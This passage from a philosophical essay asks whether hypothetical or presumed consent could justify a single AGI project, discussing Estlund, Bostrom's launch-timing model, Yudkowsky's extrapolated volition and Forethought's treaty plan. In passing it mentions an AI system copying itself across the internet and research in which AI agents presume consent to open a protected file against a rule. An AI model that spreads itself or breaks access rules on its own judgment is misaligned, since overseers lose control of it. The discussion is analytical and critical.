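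But the flight attendant's case is clearer than the case for a single AGI project. Everyone can see that the plane has crashed, whereas people dispute how dangerous AI is. Her uniform shows who is in charge, but an American project, a Chinese project and a United Nations agency could each claim everybody's obedience. If two flight attendants shouted opposite orders, Joe would have a duty to help but no clear duty to accept either's authority. Her authority also ends when the rescuers arrive, and a single project's might never end. A founder could accept that it would be wrong to refuse all control and still be right to refuse this controller, or control without a time limit.

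Employing the best experts doesn't give the project authority either. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the book that developed the theory, Estlund imagines a reply to an expert who claims power because of his knowledge: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing what people should do doesn't give someone the right to make them do it. A retired pilot on the plane might know more than the flight attendant and still have no authority over anyone. The flight attendant's training is part of the reason Joe should agree to follow her, but it counts because there is an emergency and she is on duty.

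Estlund also doubts that people could agree on who the experts are. A group with special knowledge may have biases that are hard for outsiders to detect. AI researchers know more than anyone about how their models work, but many hold shares in the companies that sell those models, and their knowledge of models doesn't cover how a new institution would use its power.

Normative consent has limits even if these difficulties can be overcome. Estlund accepts that if someone asks to touch you and you wrongly refuse, that person normally still may not touch you. So a wrongful refusal can protect your body even when it would not release you from a duty to obey. Estlund needs to explain this difference, which matters a great deal for AGI because exposing someone to a risk of death is more like touching her than like giving her an order.

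Luchino Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, makes the more basic objection that even if a wrongful refusal has no effect, it doesn't turn into consent. An election official who throws out a spoiled ballot meant for one candidate does not count it as a vote for the other. This seems right. If Joe's refusal is void, he has neither agreed nor refused, and we still need to explain why he should obey. The obvious explanation is that people were injured and the flight attendant was in the best position to organise help, which has nothing to do with consent.

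### If the reasons do the work

The same difficulty arises for every kind of hypothetical consent. Ideal choosers don't agree at random. They agree because of some reasons, and if those reasons are good enough to persuade them, they seem good enough to justify the arrangement directly. Enoch sets this out as an argument, which for AGI would run as follows:

1. A single project is justified because people would agree to it.
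2. People would agree to it because it lowers the risk of extinction.
3. So a single project is justified because it lowers the risk of extinction, and the agreement adds nothing.

A defender can reply that a cause still helps explain its effect even when it has a cause of its own. If a boy throws a stone through a window, the stone is still part of why the window broke. Enoch develops a reply along these lines. Sometimes people could agree for many different reasons, and it matters only that they would agree. When a woman lends you her ladder, you may use it whether she lent it out of kindness or to impress her sister. Something similar can be true of hypothetical consent. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, you may hold him back because he would not want to cross if he knew. You don't need to know whether his reason would be his children or his unfinished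 novel.

This reply can work for a single project if the imagined agreement is among people as they are, only better informed. One person might accept the project because she fears extinction, another because she wants cheap medicine, and a third because his religion tells him to avoid an arms race. No single reason persuades all of them, so the fact that each finds the project acceptable adds something beyond any one reason.

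Enoch's reply doesn't work for the veil of ignorance. Everyone behind the veil has the same information and aims, so they all agree for the same reason. Dworkin notes that it makes no difference there whether there are many parties or one, because nobody has anything to bargain about. Enoch admits that his reply also has trouble when the condition is that people be rational, because asking what a rational person would accept already means asking about the reasons.

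Stark gives a different answer, drawn from Rawls. Sometimes there is no independent standard for the right result, only a fair procedure. If players bet on a fair lottery, whoever wins should have the money, and we can't work out beforehand who deserves it. In the same way, principles of justice might be right because people in a fair situation would choose them, not the other way round.

A hypothetical agreement could help justify a way of dividing the proceeds of AGI, because there may be no standard for dividing them apart from what people could fairly agree on. But whether a merger makes a catastrophe less likely is a question of fact, and a fair procedure cannot make a dangerous project safe. The main argument for a single project is about danger, so hypothetical agreement does little to support it.

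Imagined agreement may also be useful as a check. People ask "What would Jesus do?" because the question helps them see what is right, and they can ask it without believing that his doing something makes it right. A government minister who asks whether a Bolivian farmer could accept the terms of an AGI project may notice that the terms promise the farmer nothing.

Dworkin argues that the contract device makes sense only if each person has rights to protect. Everyone who must sign a contract has a veto over it, and it would be odd to give people a veto if all that mattered were some overall goal, such as the greatest average welfare. He concludes that Rawls's theory rests on a right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions. The thought experiment's design already assumes this right, so the parties do not create it by agreeing.

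This is awkward for many defenders of a single project. If their underlying argument is that it minimises expected deaths, the contract adds nothing to the justification. If they believe that everybody has a right to equal concern and respect, the contract expresses that belief. But then they have to explain how a project that gives most of humanity no vote respects people equally, and it won't be enough to say that everyone would have agreed.

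### What the agreement supports

A project might claim that building AGI is permissible, that it may stop its rivals, that others must obey it, and that it wrongs nobody. Hypothetical consent supports some of these claims better than others.

Hypothetical agreement is most useful for showing that building AGI is permissible. Modern life would stop if every risk needed the consent of everyone exposed to it, so some principles must allow risks without that consent. If informed people would accept a principle that allowed the project, that is good evidence that the project is permissible. The argument mostly lacks support for its first premise, that people would accept this particular project and prefer it to safer alternatives, and the American polls did not include that question.

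Hypothetical agreement could show that people have good reason to want fewer AGI developers, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may close the others by force. The best justification for force is the danger a developer poses. A city may shut down a fireworks factory in a residential street without asking whether the owner would have agreed to it in some ideal discussion, and a government may likewise stop a laboratory that is likely to kill people. This reasoning also applies to the single project if it is dangerous, but it doesn't justify closing a careful rival so that one organisation can be the only developer.

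An advocate could reply that no laboratory is careful enough, because even a careful one pushes the others to move faster. If so, force might be justified against all competitors. That would also be a strong argument for a pause, since the project would put the same pressure on anyone outside its reach.

Hypothetical consent hardly supports the third claim, that others must obey. Stark, Simmons and Enoch all deny that an imagined agreement can establish a duty to obey. Estlund makes an exception for people who would be wrong to refuse, which might include developers in an obvious emergency who face one clearly appropriate authority. Without such an emergency, a project would need another source of authority. In a democracy, the legislature could provide it by passing a law. For foreign laboratories, it would have to come from a treaty that their own governments had joined, and even then Simmons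 would ask what gave those governments the right to bind them.

Hypothetical consent gives the least support to the claim that the project wrongs nobody. Someone who actually accepts a risk, as a surgeon's patient does, gives up most of her complaint. She doesn't give it up merely because she would have agreed, just as the owner of the painting hasn't sold it merely because he would have. If the project imprisons a dissident, she can still object, even if she would have accepted a one-in-1,000 chance of prison before she knew who she was. An imagined agreement can show at most that the project followed a principle that was reasonable towards everyone. This would answer the charge that the project singled her out or ignored her interests, but it could still owe her compensation, as Feinberg's hiker owes the owner of the cabin.

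### People who say no

These arguments are easier to make about people in general than about a particular person who refuses. Suppose a nurse in São Paulo has read the arguments for a single project and understands the risk of misalignment, but thinks the project would be more dangerous than the race and says publicly that she does not agree to it.

The project can't make up for the nurse's refusal by benefiting her. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Democracy Does Not Rest on the Consent of the Governed* (2016) describes a customer who tells a dealer he absolutely refuses to buy an amplifier. The dealer sends it anyway, along with a bill. The customer has no duty to pay, because he had refused to buy it. Likewise, if the project cures the nurse's arthritis after she has refused, it can't demand her obedience in return.

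Sometimes it is right to override a refusal that depends on ignorance. In Enoch's bridge example, you are right to hold back a man who doesn't share your language, even though he resists, until an interpreter arrives. Once the interpreter has explained the danger, his ignorance no longer justifies holding him back. The nurse has already heard the explanation, and most of the other people who would live under a single project could hear it too, since the decision will take months or years rather than seconds. A government therefore could not justify assuming their agreement because that was easier than talking to them.

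The bridge case also differs from AGI in a way that favours the defender. The man endangers only himself by crossing, but if the nurse could stop a project that really would halve the risk of extinction, her refusal would endanger everyone else. She can't have a veto, because every option will have someone who refuses it, and one option has to happen.

A government may sometimes go ahead over a person's objection, as governments do when they build dams and fight epidemics. It then has to justify this by the danger, the fairness of the terms and any part she had in the decision. It can't add that she would have agreed, because she can answer for herself. If it believes she is mistaken, it can try to persuade her.

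## Acting on wishes people have not expressed

When a patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and cannot say what she wants, surgeons operate anyway, and almost everybody approves even though she has not consented. This is the clearest case in which unspoken wishes justify action, and a defender of a single AGI project might hope to show that humanity is in the same position as the patient.

### The unconscious patient

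Suppose a car crash has left the woman unconscious and bleeding internally. The surgeon may operate because nobody can ask her and she will probably die if he waits for her to wake. He also has some evidence of what she would want, since nearly everyone wants to survive a car crash and her family may be able to tell him more. As far as he knows, she has not refused surgery. He does only what the emergency requires, so that she can decide everything else later.

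Two Canadian court cases show how much the last two conditions matter. In 1979 a doctor named David Shulman gave blood to Georgette Malette after a crash, although a nurse had found a card in her purse saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and wanted no transfusion under any circumstances. Malette recovered, but the Ontario courts held that Shulman had committed battery and awarded her $20,000. In *Murray v. McMurchy* (1949), a surgeon in British Columbia found tumours in a patient's womb during a caesarean and tied her fallopian tubes to spare her the danger of another pregnancy. He may have been right about her interests, but he lost the case because the danger was not immediate and she could have decided for herself after waking up.

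Unlike an unconscious patient, most of the people who would live with AGI can be asked what they want. Governments could hold votes, and pollsters already question thousands of people at a time. Infants and people with severe dementia can't answer, but someone who knows them can usually speak for them. People could be asked before AI systems start improving themselves, even if there will be no time afterwards, as an advocate of a single project might say. Researchers have expected this problem for years, and a surgeon who expects a complication has to discuss it with the patient before the anaesthetic.

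Keeping a project secret does not make people unable to answer either. Olle Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) recalls that physicists on the Manhattan Project could not quite rule out that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, though their report ended by calling for further work. The project went ahead with the test in July 1945 without asking anyone outside it. By then it was a single project with little left to race against, since Germany, the rival it had most feared, had surrendered two months earlier.

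Delay would be dangerous in some cases. If a laboratory's system were copying itself across the internet, governments could shut down data centres without consulting anyone, and hardly anybody would complain afterwards. That would be presumed consent in its ordinary sense, but only to stopping a system. The race between laboratories is also dangerous, but it is slow enough to leave time to ask people for their consent.

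The evidence about people's values has a different weakness. A surgeon who knows only that most people want a treatment will sometimes give it to someone who would have refused, but he can treat the next patient differently if he learns more about her. A single AGI project imposes one choice on everyone, so even if a perfect survey found that 70% of humanity would want it, the project would go against the wishes of the other 2.4 billion people.

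Polls have already found majorities of Americans against building superintelligence under present conditions. Their opposition is a little like Malette's card refusing blood transfusions, although a person can refuse superintelligence and still prefer one developer to several. A permanent monopoly is also much more than an emergency requires. A short halt would be closer to stopping a patient's bleeding, because people could still choose afterwards between a single project, regulated competition and no AGI at all. A permanent monopoly would take that choice away, much as the surgeon who tied his patient's tubes took away hers.

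### Superintelligence as surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a conscious patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass operation. It rejects the common comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient. Without it, her risk of dying on any one day is small, but she has only months to live. Everyone now alive is on course to die too, and about 170,000 people die every day. A superintelligence that did what people wanted might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

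His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives an average of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

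(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that is true whenever x is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom adds time. Researchers reduce the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in the risk of catastrophe outweighs the chance of dying before the launch. His formula gives these waits for an average person who wants to live as long as possible:

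| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, long waits make sense only when safety research moves at a moderate pace or the initial risk is very high. If research is fast, the work is soon done, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves so little that it is usually best to launch at once. Even after the best wait, the remaining risk can be very large. When the risk falls by 10% a year, it is best to launch once it has dropped to about 19%, because from then on waiting puts the average person in more danger.

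Bostrom then changes the assumptions one at a time. Caring less about the distant future lengthens the waits, and expecting a better life after superintelligence shortens them. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. To reflect this, he uses a figure from health economics and values n years of life at n^0.74, so each extra year counts for less than the one before. Someone with these values would refuse the coin toss, but in the simple model the acceptable risk would only fall from 97% to about 93%.

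In his last refinement, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists but before anyone has released it widely, because researchers can then study the real system instead of its weaker predecessors. For many settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. This part of the paper most helps the case for a single project, because a developer that pauses at that stage needs a lead over its rivals, and Bostrom thinks present leads are only a few months. But he also worries that a single dominant developer could put off the launch forever. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each generation of them may have its own reasons to wait, and no competitor would end the delay.

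The paper has narrower aims than a reader might infer from its numbers. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside digital minds and other possibilities that most people would find strange. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", because nobody controls the timing and an attempt to change it could backfire. For instance, a pause might need a system of control that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, or it might move the work into the military. He does not discuss how many projects there should be.

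### Eight billion patients

Bostrom's comparison treats humanity as one patient, but he points out that the best time to launch differs from person to person. Old and sick people cannot wait long, and poor people have less to lose. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by his formula someone with six years left should want to launch immediately, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Any date that a single project chose would be too early or too late for most people, even if they all agreed about the facts and cared only about living longer.

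In the surgery comparison, consent comes before the operation. A surgeon may tell a woman with heart disease that a bypass would add ten years to her life expectancy, and she may still say no because she wants to see her daughter's wedding in June. The surgeon doesn't then operate anyway. Bostrom himself says that the decision depends on the patient's tolerance for risk and on how much she values later years. A hospital patient makes those judgments herself, whereas Bostrom chooses the values in his models. That is reasonable for a paper about what would be prudent, but it leaves out the patient's consent, which gives a surgeon permission to operate.

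Gratitude afterwards would not replace that permission. Most survivors would probably be glad of the launch if it went well, and nobody would be left to object if it went badly, so their approval would not be evidence that the risk was worth taking.

Häggström's own analogy starts with the question that Bostrom's leaves out. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives, and a bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump it. You would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would refuse, of course. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, and notes that the driver at least asks the people whose lives he would be risking. (OpenAI released GPT-5 soon afterwards, without a catastrophe. One successful jump says little about whether the odds were acceptable.)

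Refusal is too easy in the taxi example, because nobody loses more than five minutes by waiting. The comparison would be fairer to Bostrom if one passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital lay across the canal. Saving five minutes might then save his life, and he could sensibly accept a 1% or even a 10% risk of death. If he had passed out, the driver could presume his consent, but would still have to ask the other two passengers, who are healthy and awake. The sick man's unspoken wishes can justify risking his own life but not theirs. The world similarly contains both people whom AGI might save and people who would rather wait until it is safer.

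### How many people have to agree

Häggström doubts that the medical rule can be extended to projects that affect everyone. If each person had to consent, each would have a veto, and hardly anyone could build anything large. If a project needed only some people's consent, others would bear its effects without being able to opt out, and he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that "informed consent" is then the wrong name. Häggström asks instead for democratic consent, meaning elections in which AI risk is a main issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he wants agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

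This demand for actual consent from most people applies to a single project as much as to a competing company. It would be hard to meet, because no existing institution could hold a worldwide vote and many governments would not allow a free one. A vote would also take time, and if AGI were going to end all deaths at once, a six-month delay would lead to about 31 million deaths. But that is less than 0.4% of the world's population, so if the debate made extinction even half a percentage point less likely, the delay would save more lives on average than were lost. Laboratories could also continue safety research while people voted.

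Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would make them live longest. He suspects that an ordinary person, offered the chance to live to 1,000 in return for some risk that AI would kill everyone by 2030, would not settle on 95%, or 20%, or even 1%, but would wonder what the questioner had been smoking. To launch anyway would be paternalism. He gives no survey for this, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has at least named a figure. Aaronson will accept a risk of extinction of up to 2%, which he calls his Faust parameter. In Bostrom's simplest model, a person who cared only about life expectancy would stop at 2% only if superintelligence added about ten months to a 40-year lifespan. Aaronson expects far more than that from it, so he must care about something the model omits, such as whether humanity continues. (Häggström adds that a limit of 2%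 for each release would be no protection, because after 35 releases extinction would be more likely than survival.)

Bostrom anticipates part of this, noting that what people say they want may differ from what is prudent for them, because they care about their grandchildren or future generations, or because they misjudge the risks or their own interests. Someone who misjudges the risks may need correcting, but someone who cares about future generations has made no mistake, and we cannot work out what she would agree to from a calculation that ignores that concern.

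Häggström also thinks that the restriction to existing people lets Bostrom disown his conclusions whenever someone objects to them. That is partly unfair, since the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", states the restriction. But Bostrom says that his findings support no particular policy and then ends by summing them up in a practical motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which a reader who remembers nothing else will take as advice.

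### What humanity would want if it knew more

Someone could try to answer Häggström's complaint by finding out what people really want, including their concern for others, and correcting only their mistakes. The American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an AI system that would do this. He uses "volition" to mean what a person wants once mistakes are set aside. In an example from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. An entry also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* on LessWrong, a forum where many of Yudkowsky's followers write, says the AI should do "what we want it to do and not what we tell it to".

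Yudkowsky's AI would predict what each person would wish for if everyone were better informed, thought faster, were closer to who they want to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where the predictions agreed. He describes three things that can weaken a prediction. Spread means that nobody could say which of several wishes a person would end up with. Muddle means that a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not she got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved person's wish to the present one. The distance is short for Fred, who would accept box B as soon as someone opened the lid. Other wishes might take him years of education to understand, and some might make no sense to him at all.

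A strong, settled wish of 10% of people could cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%, so agreement would not mean a simple majority. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need less evidence to prevent something than to bring it about. It should prevent anything that would probably horrify our distant, wiser selves, but it should not fill the world with cheesecake just because those selves would love it for reasons we can't follow. The AI's first task would be to work out whether people would want such a system at all. If they would prefer another arrangement, it should turn itself into that, and if they would want none, it should shut down.

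Unlike the veil of ignorance, this method would keep each person's own concerns and add knowledge, so it is closer to the consent that Enoch thinks can protect people's deepest commitments.

### Does the plan give its builders a mandate?

A project that claims it needs no permission, because its machine will do whatever everyone would want, has to build the machine before it can predict anything, and building it is the dangerous part. Yudkowsky once argued on a mailing list that, if the system works correctly, starting it is itself an approximation of humanity's extrapolated will at work. But nobody can know beforehand that it will. The builders would be like a lawyer who sells a client's house because he is sure that a sealed letter, which he may open only after the sale, contains the client's instruction to sell. If it does, he was lucky, but he still had no authority on the day of the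 sale, for much the same reason that the owner of Dworkin's painting had not sold it.

Yudkowsky's advice to human beings also counts against the builders. He thinks a helpful person should not guess at a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out someone's wishes while that person protests. He exempts a superintelligent AI from this rule because it could predict far better than people can and would not share our habit of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. Until the AI exists, though, the project's founders are like that politician, because they are human beings who claim that everyone would want what they are doing.

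The founders would also decide how to improve people's wishes. Yudkowsky says that the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, but admits that they have to choose the definition of volition the AI starts from. Different definitions might lead to different results even after the AI had revised them. Suppose one programmer is a Catholic and another an atheist. They have to tell the AI what counts as knowing more, including whether people learn from prayer or only from experiments and argument. Each will suspect that the other's definition settles the question of God in advance. The programmers must also decide whose minds to include and how far ahead to predict. The billions of people whose wishes they are improving have no say in any of this.

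He argues that careful builders would nevertheless agree. He imagines terrorists who are programming a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist in the same position. They couldn't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't listen, so they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world's improved wishes. They should then follow that advice themselves. The argument works somewhat like a veil of ignorance, since it excludes any advice that favours the adviser. It gives builders a good reason to include everyone, but only if they already worry about being unfair.

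If several projects all adopted the plan, it would matter much less which of them finished first. In the earlier example of two laboratories, neither wanted to cheat when each valued the other's success almost as highly as its own. Yudkowsky similarly wanted a starting point that people would have no motive to fight over. So his plan is as much an alternative to a monopoly as an argument for one. Someone would still have to stop careless developers, but a careful project could leave other careful projects alone.

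### If the wishes do not converge

Better-informed people may still disagree. The sister who puts liberty first and the sister who puts survival first might learn everything there is to know about AI and disagree as much as before. Yudkowsky recognized this problem and proposed that the AI leave people's options open where their future decisions are unpredictable. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic for the AI to predict, he thought it should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down instead of guessing, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely".

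That is a sensible rule for a machine, but it would not undo the project. By the time the AI reported that people did not agree, the project would have built the most powerful system in the world and, if it was a single project, shut down its rivals. It would then have a monopoly but no instructions, and the programmers whom the AI called would have to decide what to do next, which is the power the plan was supposed to keep from them. This would be even more awkward if people disagreed about whether there should be a single project.

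Yudkowsky also considers a safeguard called the Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would give one person a veto for all of humanity, and Yudkowsky also doubts that the judge could recognise a good result. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. He takes this as a reason not to give the past a veto over the future. It is also a reason to be cautious about claiming consent, because it would be strange to say that people have agreed to a future that would horrify almost everyone now alive.

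Yudkowsky did not regard the plan as finished. He wrote that parts of the essay were out of date within two days, and that he might scrap the whole idea by 2005. He now wants something quite different. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book that governments should ban advanced AI worldwide, because they expect it to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

### How an AI should act and who may build it

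Some researchers want AI systems themselves to reason like contractualists. They are answering a different question, though their work is easily mistaken for support for a particular developer. Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, rather than try to find the one true morality and program it in. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

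*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a method for everyday decisions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate a bargain, but that is usually too slow, so the AI should take shortcuts. It can follow a rule that summarises earlier bargains or, in unusual cases, imagine the negotiation and do what the parties would have agreed to. In one type of case, an AI agent needs a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it cannot contact. A rule forbids opening the file, but opening it may benefit everyone, including the collaborator. The agent has to presume consent, much as the neighbour did when breaking into the flooded flat.

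The researchers tried four ways of prompting language models on 240 cases of this kind. Keeping the rule was right in half of them, and in the other half both sides gained if the agent broke it. Models that reasoned from rules did well on the first half and badly on the second. Models that imagined a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the longest answers. A prompt that told models to decide first which method the case needed achieved much of that accuracy with less computation. The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, so the experiment shows that models can apply the method but not that absent people would have agreed.

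An AI's fair treatment of people does not give anyone the right to build AGI. A project might seize every rival laboratory by force and then train an AI that bargains scrupulously on behalf of everyone it meets. The AI's fairness would matter a great deal to the people who had to live with it, but it would come too late to justify the seizure. Conversely, a project approved by a clear vote could still produce an AI that treats people badly.

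Applying the researchers' method to the founding decision itself would not help a project that wanted to avoid asking people for their consent. Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining is especially important in new situations that involve many parties and need a definite agreement, and a plan to merge the world's AI companies fits that description closely. Their suggested measure of a good bargain multiplies together what each person gains compared with having no agreement, so an arrangement that leaves even one person no better off scores zero. Applied to eight billion people, this measure would come close to the universal veto that Häggström thought would stop every large project.

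The measure would also reward developers for having started a race. Suppose a laboratory and the public have 10 units of benefit to divide. If neither would get anything without an agreement, the product of their gains is largest when each gets 5. Now suppose the laboratory would race ahead without an agreement and gain 4, while the public gained nothing. If the laboratory's share is a, the product is (a − 4) × (10 − a), which is largest when a is 7, so the public gets 3 instead of 5. An AI that fairly worked out what the two sides would agree to, starting from the world as it is, would therefore give the public less because of a danger the laboratory created.

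## Terms people could accept, and whether the terms would hold

The terms matter as much in an agreement about AGI as they did in that bargain. Anyone who accepted a single project would be accepting one with particular rules about who votes, who shares the proceeds and who can switch the machines off.

Different kinds of hypothetical agreement lead to different rules. Hobbes's frightened people would accept a ruler who promises them nothing. Someone behind a worldwide veil of ignorance might turn out to be a voter in the leading country, a foreigner or a dissident, so she would want a share of the benefits wherever she lived, a way to remove the project's managers, and rights that the managers could not suspend. Under Scanlon's test, the managers could hold an unchecked power only if safety required it, and people who bore the risks would need something in return.

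### Forethought's terms

Forethought argues that six features become more desirable if the first AGI project might become a world government, though it does not claim that they are best all things considered. Some of its reasons concern fairness or safety, and others concern what governments would accept or do.

| Feature | Reasons of fairness or safety | Reasons of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Governments lead the project | Company boards were not designed to hold political power, and a chief executive could ignore them | A government would probably seize a private project anyway, in haste |
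| Several governments share control | If one turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it | |
| Only democracies govern | Worldwide voting might bring authoritarians to power | The United States would not give up so much power |
| The arrangement is interim | People will design better rules later, with help from AI | |
| Each country has a fixed, weighted vote | No country can gain power by multiplying its population, and small countries do not get far more votes per person than large ones | The United States would find it easier to accept |
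| Outsiders get benefits and assurances | Everyone should gain from AGI | Outsiders have less reason to steal the technology or attack the project |

Forethought admits that fixed weights could become unfair if populations changed a lot.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a plan and a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. They would ban advanced AI training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. Companies could buy shares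 but not vote.

Votes would be proportional to shares, and a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The second requirement matters because it could be the only check on the United States. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of 77, which is just over two thirds. To pass a measure, it would then need only to persuade five of its eight fellow founders. The other countries could never pass anything that the United States opposed, including an amendment to the treaty.

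Countries outside the project would get a share of the profits, access to some of its models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. In return, they could not train very large models without permission. Any country that refused would lose all AI-related trade, and agreement under that threat is hardly the unforced kind that Scanlon has in mind.

Forethought concedes that this membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founders together have about 9% of the world's people. Forethought defends the membership on the grounds that nothing better may be feasible, since the United States might otherwise build AGI alone.

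That is a good reason for an outsider to prefer this plan to an American monopoly, but it does not make the plan fair. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that he will return this child only if its parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The parents may well be convinced, but the kidnapper cannot use this argument to justify himself to them, because he is the one keeping the child. Similarly, a Bolivian farmer might accept an American majority as the lesser evil, but an American president could not cite her acceptance as proof that the terms were fair if he was the one refusing better ones.

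MacAskill (2026) has also become more hesitant about his own plan. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a copy of the plan with footnotes, he writes that he now thinks it more likely that AI will improve itself less dramatically and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons.

### Agreeing in good faith

Suppose ten friends agree that whoever draws the short straw will give all his savings to the others. If one of them knows that he would refuse to pay, he has not really agreed. Rawls applied a similar idea to the people in the original position, who "cannot enter into agreements that may have consequences they cannot accept", because they must be able to keep their word even if things go badly for them. He called the burdens that could make this impossible the strains of commitment.

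Waldron (2015), in *The Strains of Commitment*, explains how this counts against maximising average welfare, which might require some people to lose their freedom for larger gains to others. Nobody could promise in good faith to put up with that. The argument does not depend on maximin, which Waldron considers a precarious basis for Rawls's principles. Harsanyi's traveller, who risks a plane crash to take a better job in Chicago, is not a counterexample, because if she dies she has no promise left to keep.

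When applied to AGI, the strains of commitment would count heavily against autocracy but hardly at all against extinction. A dissident who agreed to an unchecked project might have to accept life in prison, and she could not honestly promise to do so. If competing projects killed everyone, nobody would be left to keep or break the agreement. A parent could object that she cannot accept her children's death either. But if any risk of such a consequence ruled out an option, no option would be left, including a pause.

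Hypothetical consent is therefore more useful for comparing the terms of a project than for choosing between a project and a race. A person can ask whether she could accept the terms if she were among the people they treated worst. She could not accept terms that let the managers imprison their critics, but she could probably accept terms under which, at worst, she would pay more tax or lose a job at a rival laboratory.

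Rawls also wanted a just society to last because its members willingly supported it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that stability based on a compromise between hostile interests, or on obedience to force, would not count. A project with a decisive strategic advantage could last for centuries without anyone's support, so its survival would not show that people could live with its terms. Rawls also required people to know the principles that govern them, which would exclude secret terms, such as an undisclosed instruction to an AI system to obey the president before the law.

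Rawls thought the parties should be cautious partly because they choose once and can never renegotiate. An interim project would be easier to accept, just as people accept losing an election because there will be another one. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would make lasting arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But if AGI led to superintelligence within months, most of the important decisions would come before the five years were up.

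### When interim terms really changed

Forethought took the idea of an interim agreement from Intelsat, an organisation that governments set up in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the terms changed. Under the interim terms, the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% beyond the American share, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. In return for early control, it promised to negotiate lasting terms later. Those terms took effect in 1973, capping its votes at 40% and moving management of the system from an American company to Intelsat itself.

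The United States kept its promise, but under favourable conditions. Everyone expected its technical lead to shrink, and it cared most about early decisions such as which type of satellite to use. A lead in AGI might grow instead, in which case renegotiation would come when the other members had the least to bargain with. Forethought accepts that the United States might also be less willing in that case to trade later influence for early control.

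The treaty would also have to settle what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, the country that benefits from the old terms can stall. It would be safer to end the project's authority on a fixed date unless the members renewed it.

Even a fixed end date needs someone to enforce it. Rost discusses the Roman Republic's dictators, whom the Senate appointed in emergencies for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that dictators lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they did not. The managers of a superintelligence project might have much less to fear if they stayed on.

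### What working checks are worth

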